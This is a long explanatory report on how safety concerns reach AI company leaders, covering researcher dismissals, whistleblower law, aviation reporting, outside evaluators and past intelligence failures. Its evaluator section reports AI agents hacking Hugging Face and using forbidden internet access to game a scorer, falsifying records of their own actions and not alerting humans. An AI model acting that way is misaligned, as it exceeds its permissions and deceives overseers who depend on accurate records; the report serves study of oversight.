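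In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this. A company would find it equally hard to prove that it didn't retaliate, so the remaining staff can't be sure whether it did.

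### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A larger dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

The company's inquiry reportedly began after a September press article about Astra described a design that improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and then to show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team found disappearing messages exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed the three on 1 October.

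Each of them describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack together with Redwood. He says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
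- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it. The three wrote that she clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told an executive.

In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied that they were the source of the article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the top executives). If that is true, some of OpenAI's leaders knew about at least some of these contacts, though it wouldn't show that they had approved every message.

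Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders said in a statement on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (printed in full in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). They said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. KJZZ reported that the company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

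OpenAI's account is plausible, because details of a new model's design are valuable to competitors and a company has good reason to investigate when they appear in the press. The researchers' account is plausible too, since all three worked on safety, two had helped investigate the company's most embarrassing incident, and Korbak says he never got specific reasons in writing. OpenAI has published no evidence of the violations. It says it keeps employment matters private, which protects the people involved but prevents anyone from checking its claims.

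Colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern will respond to what they think happened. The three wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", and that employees no longer know where they stand. A strict rule about outside contacts would do less harm than an unclear one, because employees could still tell METR whatever the rule allowed. If they don't know what is allowed, they may say nothing.

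The letter went to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed models' reasoning needs to stay visible, and that they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. The House Democrats gave Altman until 13 November to say exactly what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

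Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### What the law protects

Three laws matter most here, and Congress has yet to pass one of them:

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
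| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to respond to a specific danger | Pending on 5 November 2026 |

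SB 53 bars companies that train the most powerful models from punishing covered employees for reporting a danger to certain people, or from making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but they need reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule partly solves the problem of proof that Sayidali and colleagues describe.

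Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

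This would get a warning past a reluctant manager, but it has large gaps. For example, SB 53 wouldn't cover a software engineer on ChatGPT's billing system who noticed that a model under test had reached the internet, because assessing safety risks isn't her job. The act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A safety researcher who finds sloppy monitoring may not be able to say whether it could lead to that much harm.

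The quarterly reports to directors have to include only the warnings that arrive through the anonymous process. SB 53 can protect employees from retaliation if they email an executive instead, as the two OpenAI employees did, but their warning may never reach the board.

Talking to an outside safety organisation is riskier. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote that California whistleblowers generally have protection when they go to the government or report inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private third parties, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan concluded that the three OpenAI researchers were therefore unlikely to legally count as whistleblowers. SB 53 might cover Korbak's separate claim that OpenAI punished him for warnings he gave internally, if those warnings concerned a big enough danger. The outcome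 would then depend on OpenAI's motive, which is disputed.

The European rules cover more kinds of people. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also go straight to the authorities. They can go to the press if they have already reported the breach and nobody took appropriate action, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. The report must concern a breach of the law or a reasonable suspicion of one. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, so badly monitored tests might count as a breach. It is much less clear how far the directive would protect a researcher employed in San Francisco by an American company.

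The federal bill would probably suit the two OpenAI employees best, because it covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, even if the company broke no other law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The attempt failed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills that month.

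All three laws mainly deal with retaliation after it has happened. A researcher who wins her case two years later may get compensation, but the ruling will come too late to affect the release she was worried about. The laws also can't stop colleagues from treating her as a troublemaker.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

Robinson thinks AI companies should learn from aviation, which has had a confidential reporting system in the United States since 1976. On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction some weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

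The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had an obvious reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run it instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report of something that went wrong or nearly did.
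2. NASA's analysts read it, and may phone the person for details.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the sender.
4. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. It also puts anonymised reports in a public database.

The FAA has promised not to use the reports to punish people. If someone broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the agency normally won't fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

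People trust the system enough to have sent NASA more than two million reports, many of them about their own errors, which people are normally very reluctant to admit. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The system has led to specific fixes, such as changes to confusing charts and procedures.

It's much harder to show that the system has prevented crashes. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training, radar and collision warnings have all improved too, and nobody has run an experiment in which some airlines had the system and others didn't. NASA warns against treating the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

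An AI version of NASA's aviation reporting system would face two difficulties that NASA doesn't. Removing names protects pilots because thousands of them fly the same type of aircraft into the same airports, but perhaps five people know about a particular failure in an unreleased AI model, and their employer could easily work out who wrote the report. Whoever ran the system would also have trouble publishing the details without giving away the company's secrets.

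The other difficulty is that the FAA's promise protects pilots from the regulator, while AI researchers mostly fear their employers. A government could fairly easily create a similar neutral recipient by letting staff at every AI company report to an agency that neither regulates the companies nor competes with them. That agency could tell Anthropic about a hazard found at OpenAI, the kind of warning that TWA never got about the mountain. But it couldn't promise a researcher that she would keep her job unless the law also barred her employer from firing her for reporting.

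## What do evaluators, partners and advisory councils pass on to AI executives?

Outside evaluators can criticise an AI company without losing their jobs, so they should find it easier to be frank than its employees do. But the company usually decides whether to let them in and what to show them. Five questions help in judging how independent an evaluator is:

1. Who selects it? A company that can choose its evaluator may choose a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants another invitation has a reason to be lenient.
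2. Who pays it? An evaluator that lives on a company's fees could lose them by reporting bad news.
3. What may it see? It can't report a failed test that the company never shows it.
4. How long does it have? Evaluators on a short visit have to rely on whatever documents and staff the company has ready.
5. May it publish? If the findings go only to the company, the manager who receives them can soften or bury them. Directors can read a published report without that manager's help.

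METR, a nonprofit evaluator, doesn't take payment from AI companies for its independent assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. It relies on donors, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* summarises OpenAI's account of its work in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government. According to that account, AISI's researchers tested unreleased versions of models with some safeguards removed, read internal policies and saw the models' written reasoning. They also met OpenAI weekly and sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. But companies give this access voluntarily. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From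 UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relied on the *Financial Times* and its unnamed sources.

Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

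| | METR, on the Hugging Face attack | AISI | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | OpenAI | Each company decides whether to admit it | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Donors, plus free use of OpenAI's models | The British government | Anthropic |
| What it may see | Records that OpenAI supplied, and interviews | At OpenAI, unreleased models and internal policies | Access like an employee's, with details unsettled in October |
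| How long it has | Six days | At OpenAI, continuing work with weekly meetings | Unclear |
| Whether it may publish | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions | It publishes some findings | Anthropic may have to approve its reports |

AISI has the safest income of the three, but that didn't get it access to Mythos 5.1.

### When someone else pays the auditor

The strongest experimental evidence on selection and payment comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

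- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
- They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

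Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation across the pollutants measured, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

This is good evidence that auditors skew their findings to suit whoever hires them, and that different rules can largely stop it. But the changes were made together, so we can't tell how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

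Repeat measurements would be difficult in AI, where evaluators have no check as reliable as putting a second probe in a chimney. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, said it is hard to know whether results mean much outside the settings tested. If two evaluators disagree about a model, one of them may be biased, or they may have tested it differently. The Gujarat regulator could also make plants accept auditors they hadn't chosen, whereas an AI company can refuse.

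A factory owner in Gujarat presumably knew that his chimney was dirty, so a lenient audit deceived mainly the regulator. A lenient AI evaluation can also deceive the executive who paid for it, because the executive may know less about the model than the evaluator does. Executives therefore have a selfish reason to copy part of the Gujarat design, for example by letting a neutral body choose the evaluator.

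### Six days inside OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood, to investigate what the agents had done and why. One of the METR investigators, Ajeya Cotra, was among the safety specialists OpenAI's old board had considered as directors.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a planned two-day visit to OpenAI that became three visits totalling six days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data and often got it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and the investigators could say whether it had cut anything important.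 They said it hadn't, except where noted.

By the second visit, the investigators had transcripts of about 285 agents' work. To find out how much was missing, they drew a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent one another. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and most of the other seven to a particular agent.

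This check is a practical way to deal with selective reporting because it let the investigators estimate how much they hadn't seen. OpenAI had picked many of the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean it was hiding anything. But if the investigators had left after two days as planned, they would have had to publish without most of the evidence.

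### What the investigators added, and what they couldn't check

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators' report gave more detail on how the agents behaved. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 in the attack, which people had previously thought involved only one or two.

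The two reports also differ on motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as acting "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". The investigators told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of finding one another (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). By the investigators' account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate.

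The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small tests of the technique, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. They should still concern executives, because staff rely on such records to find out what a model did. If a model can alter them, information can go missing before any employee sees it. The investigators also searched for agents that tried to alert a human, and found between three and six that briefly considered it but none that did.

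The investigators couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents to analyse it. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was one of the two involved in the attack. The investigators caught some of its errors late and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated.

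That scope left out who at OpenAI had known what. The best public evidence on this is OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI writes there that around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using such a board during a test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI writes, the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

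If that is accurate, safety information was clearly filtered, because employees had seen an important sign of danger that the leaders in charge of incidents didn't know about or didn't understand. But OpenAI has some interest in this version being believed, and executives had at least a general warning from the two employees' emails about poor monitoring, which they received before the attack.

The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they write that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission suggests that even an evaluator who refuses a company's money needs to stay on good terms with it.

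### Outsiders who weren't invited

OpenAI first heard of the breach when the victim, Hugging Face, announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Other partners have been less forthcoming. Microsoft, for example, released a version of GPT-4 in India without first going through the safety review it had agreed with OpenAI.

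Security researchers also bring companies unsolicited bad news. In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems using an Anthropic model. The flaw could have let them read employees' messages on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, according to DT Next. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, said, "We just felt like they were angry at us." Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

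In September, Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. The report stalled until Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised, which is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account.

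Stuckey was hostile to one report and helpful with the other, so an unreceptive executive wasn't the only obstacle. Objective-See's report stalled with staff below him, and it moved forward because Wardle had friends at OpenAI he could call. A researcher with the same finding and no friends there might have waited much longer.

Official partners seem to get quicker answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that someone who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. TMCnet reports that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI chose to publicise this example, and journalists chose the other two, so we can't tell from them how the company handles a typical report.

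### Eight experts on well-being

Some companies also appoint expert panels whose advice they don't have to follow. OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, in a post of the same name, and said the members would advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy ways of interacting with AI. Within hours, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he hadn't warned his staff.

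The eight members unanimously warned OpenAI about the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which also relies on the *Journal*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and thought minors would almost certainly get around the age limit. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and said the company risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The worry about minors was reasonable, since OpenAI's age checks at one point misclassified about 12% of under-age users as adults.

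OpenAI kept working on the feature. In early March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely, saying it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. It said the feature was still coming.

On this account, the council stated its advice plainly and the company initially overruled it. The advice may have contributed to the postponement, but OpenAI's stated reasons don't show whether it did. The timing made the council's job harder, because Altman announced the feature on the same day OpenAI introduced the council. To follow the council's advice, he would have had to go back on a public promise, whereas he could easily have accepted the advice a month earlier. OpenAI had already been consulting many of the members informally, so it could have asked them before the announcement.

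We have very little evidence about what executives' personal advisers tell them. An expert council has a list of members and a published purpose, but when an investor or an old friend advises a chief executive privately, usually neither of them writes it down or has much reason to make it public. The Musk trial produced sworn testimony about what Altman told his directors and colleagues, but we learn little from it about what his confidants told him. Theories of biased advice may well describe such advisers, but that is a guess based on their incentives.

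### Evaluators with desks

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might pass trade secrets to competitors. Details of how a company trained a model can be valuable to rivals and also necessary for judging the model's risks. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports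 by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff had started work in its offices with company equipment and nearly the same access as its own risk researchers, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports. The METR staff can't see customer data, privileged legal discussions or, normally, the design of the models. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague. It can't veto what METR publishes. It can redact only certain narrow categories of information, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

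METR's earlier work for Anthropic suggests that this freedom matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. One case can't prove that companies tolerate criticism, but it is evidence against the idea that evaluators must flatter a company to be invited back.

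Findings can also reach a company's leaders through private reports. In March, a METR employee tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. Anthropic received the 26-page report, while only some of the tester's colleagues at METR received a redacted version, according to METR (2026). A private report can be more detailed than a public one, but executives and directors then depend on whoever at the company receives it to pass on the findings.

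OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
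| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements are worth having, and OpenAI can't redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable. But the agreements give assessors much less access than employees have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of the teams. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees.

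The rules on those conversations matter most for warnings from staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So an employee who fears her managers would have to reveal herself to the company before telling Apollo much. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote on X that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

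OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Such a check would be especially useful to the company's directors, who otherwise depend on management to report its own lapses. The agreements were only two weeks old at the start of December. Transluce and OpenAI plan another assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, in which Transluce would also receive information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

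## How have advisers and aides distorted intelligence reaching governments?

Outsiders can rarely follow a warning through an AI company, from the person who first had it to the executive who needed it. After some disasters, governments have let official inquiries follow intelligence through their own ranks in this way, with access to secret papers and the officials who wrote them. One such inquiry examined how American leaders came to believe wrongly in 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons, and another examined how Israeli leaders came to believe wrongly in 1973 that Egypt wasn't about to attack.

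### One claim on its way to the United Nations

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq could make biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American troops invaded the following month, and investigators found no such laboratories. In 2005 the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, said the US intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission's *Case Study* traces the claim about mobile laboratories mainly to one Iraqi asylum seeker, codenamed Curveball.

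Curveball talked to German intelligence, which the commission calls only a "foreign service". The Germans wouldn't let American agencies question him, but they sent their notes to a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch didn't try to find out whether he was honest. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought checking him was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether his story was technically plausible, but they couldn't question him either.

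US intelligence analysts grew more certain even though they still relied on the same man. In December 2000 they wrote that a single source "suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they couldn't confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In October 2002 the agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for US leaders.

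The estimate attributed its claims about the laboratories to several sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them, and the others one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the other sources a fabricator in May 2002 but hadn't recalled his report, so analysts kept using it. The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". This apparently meant that his designs could work, but most readers would take it to mean that he was reliable.

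Several people had doubts before the estimate came out:

| When | Doubt | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official who met Curveball found him hung over and fluent in English, though the Germans had said he spoke none | The official told CIA colleagues informally. Supervisors got an email about it on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and couldn't find him | The CIA told its own weapons analysts but no analysts elsewhere |
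| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the laboratories took | Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service thought parts of his behaviour typical of fabricators, though it believed much of his story | CIA analysts still trusted his technical detail |

### The last four months

The most serious warning came at a lunch in late September or early October 2002, when a CIA division chief asked a German representative for access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the German said that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that his service would officially deny this to avoid embarrassment.

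The division chief says he told three CIA offices about his doubt. But he thought the news was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence and nobody had told him how much depended on Curveball.

On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, held a meeting to settle how far to trust the source. One of the division chief's managers argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master of [the Curveball] case" and largely accepted her view.

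In his draft summary the next day, the assistant wrote that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review". He mentioned only towards the end that the Germans might be "downgrading" their opinion of him. He also listed as evidence that American contractors had replicated the laboratory's design, adding "(it works)". *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later investigated this and concluded that nobody had built a working copy; apparently there were only drawings.

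The manager says that she then took her concerns to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, and that he told her she wasn't qualified to judge Curveball. Pavitt didn't recall the meeting, but he told the commission he would have agreed that the decision belonged to the analysts.

The witnesses disagree even more about what happened next. The division chief says he saw a draft of Powell's speech, crossed out the material from Curveball and warned McLaughlin in person. He remembers McLaughlin saying, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and none appears on his official calendar. Pavitt and the manager recall hearing about a meeting, but only from the division chief. McLaughlin does remember asking the weapons analyst about Curveball and getting strong assurances.

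The division chief also says he mentioned problems with the German reporting to George Tenet, the CIA's director, by phone the night before the speech. Tenet says they didn't discuss it.

The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but not that he had heard the details. It observed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA. It found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts to Powell, who had spent several days trying to remove weak material from his speech.

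The CIA did not question Curveball until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports that May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the agency had meanwhile forced out analysts who argued that it should admit its mistake.

### Briefings that hid how little was known

The president's daily brief, a set of short articles that intelligence officers present each morning, made thin evidence look stronger. The commission found that the articles conveyed little uncertainty and that some headlines were more alarming than the text below them. Several articles based on one source could also look like separate confirmations. When a senior reader asked a follow-up question, the agencies often answered in another article, so one official's question could make a topic seem more important to the other readers.

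Some leaders also got intelligence from outside the agencies. Staff under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, produced their own analysis of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda and told senior officials that the links were closer than the agencies believed. Senators Pat Roberts and Carl Levin asked for an investigation. The DoD Inspector General's *Text Version of DOD IG Report on the Office of Special Plans* (2007) found that when Feith's staff briefed Tenet, they left out a slide criticising the agencies' methods. They later showed the slide to White House officials, so Tenet couldn't answer the criticism.

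The Defense Department's own news service, DVIDS, stressed in *IG Report* (2007) the finding that the work of Feith's office was legal and authorised, though some of it may have been inappropriate. In *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing* (2007), Levin accused the office of helping to make the case for war. Feith called it "bizarre" to describe authorised work as inappropriate, according to Fox News' *Pentagon defends pre-Iraq war intelligence*. His successor, Eric Edelman, replied that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and his deputy had ordered the work, The Washington Times (2007) reported.

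Edelman's reply has some merit, because a leader who doubts his agencies is entitled to a second opinion. But the leader also needs to hear the agencies' response to that opinion. Officials who saw only the policy office's briefing could not easily tell whether the office had found something the agencies missed or used evidence they had good reason to reject.

In Britain, ministers missed information because Tony Blair's government made decisions informally. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq. Hennessy's *A systems failure at the heart of government* quotes the review's finding that officials wrote excellent papers that the Cabinet never discussed. Blair and his foreign and defence secretaries briefed the other ministers orally. Without papers in advance, those ministers had little chance to prepare difficult questions, and most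 of what they heard came from the three people whose policy they were supposed to examine.

Butler didn't accuse politicians of deliberately distorting the intelligence, according to the Acronym Institute. In conclusions quoted in Gresham College's *The Gresham Cabinet Reader*, he also avoided claiming that earlier governments had worked better. Blair agreed that a small group planning military action would in future operate as a formal Cabinet committee, according to the *Executive Summary* of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry.

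### Israel's lost week

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel's military intelligence had warned of war only at about 4.30 that morning, and predicted that it would start at 6 p.m. The attack came at about 2 p.m., before the army could properly call up its reserves.

The Agranat Commission (1974), led by Israel's Supreme Court president, Shimon Agranat, questioned 58 witnesses in four months, according to JTA's *Nation stunned by Agranat Committee report many see Elazar as scapegoat*. The commission blamed Israel's surprise at the October 1973 attack by Egypt and Syria mainly on a belief that intelligence officers called "the conception". They thought that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had enough air power to attack deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't launch a full-scale war without Egypt.

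Officers interpreted new reports to fit this belief. They saw the troops along the Suez Canal as part of an Egyptian exercise and the Syrian build-up as defensive. On 2 October they opened an assessment with a warning that Syria planned a major attack to take the Golan Heights, but then wrote that the Syrians didn't think they could succeed alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. This gave readers a reason to ignore the warning.

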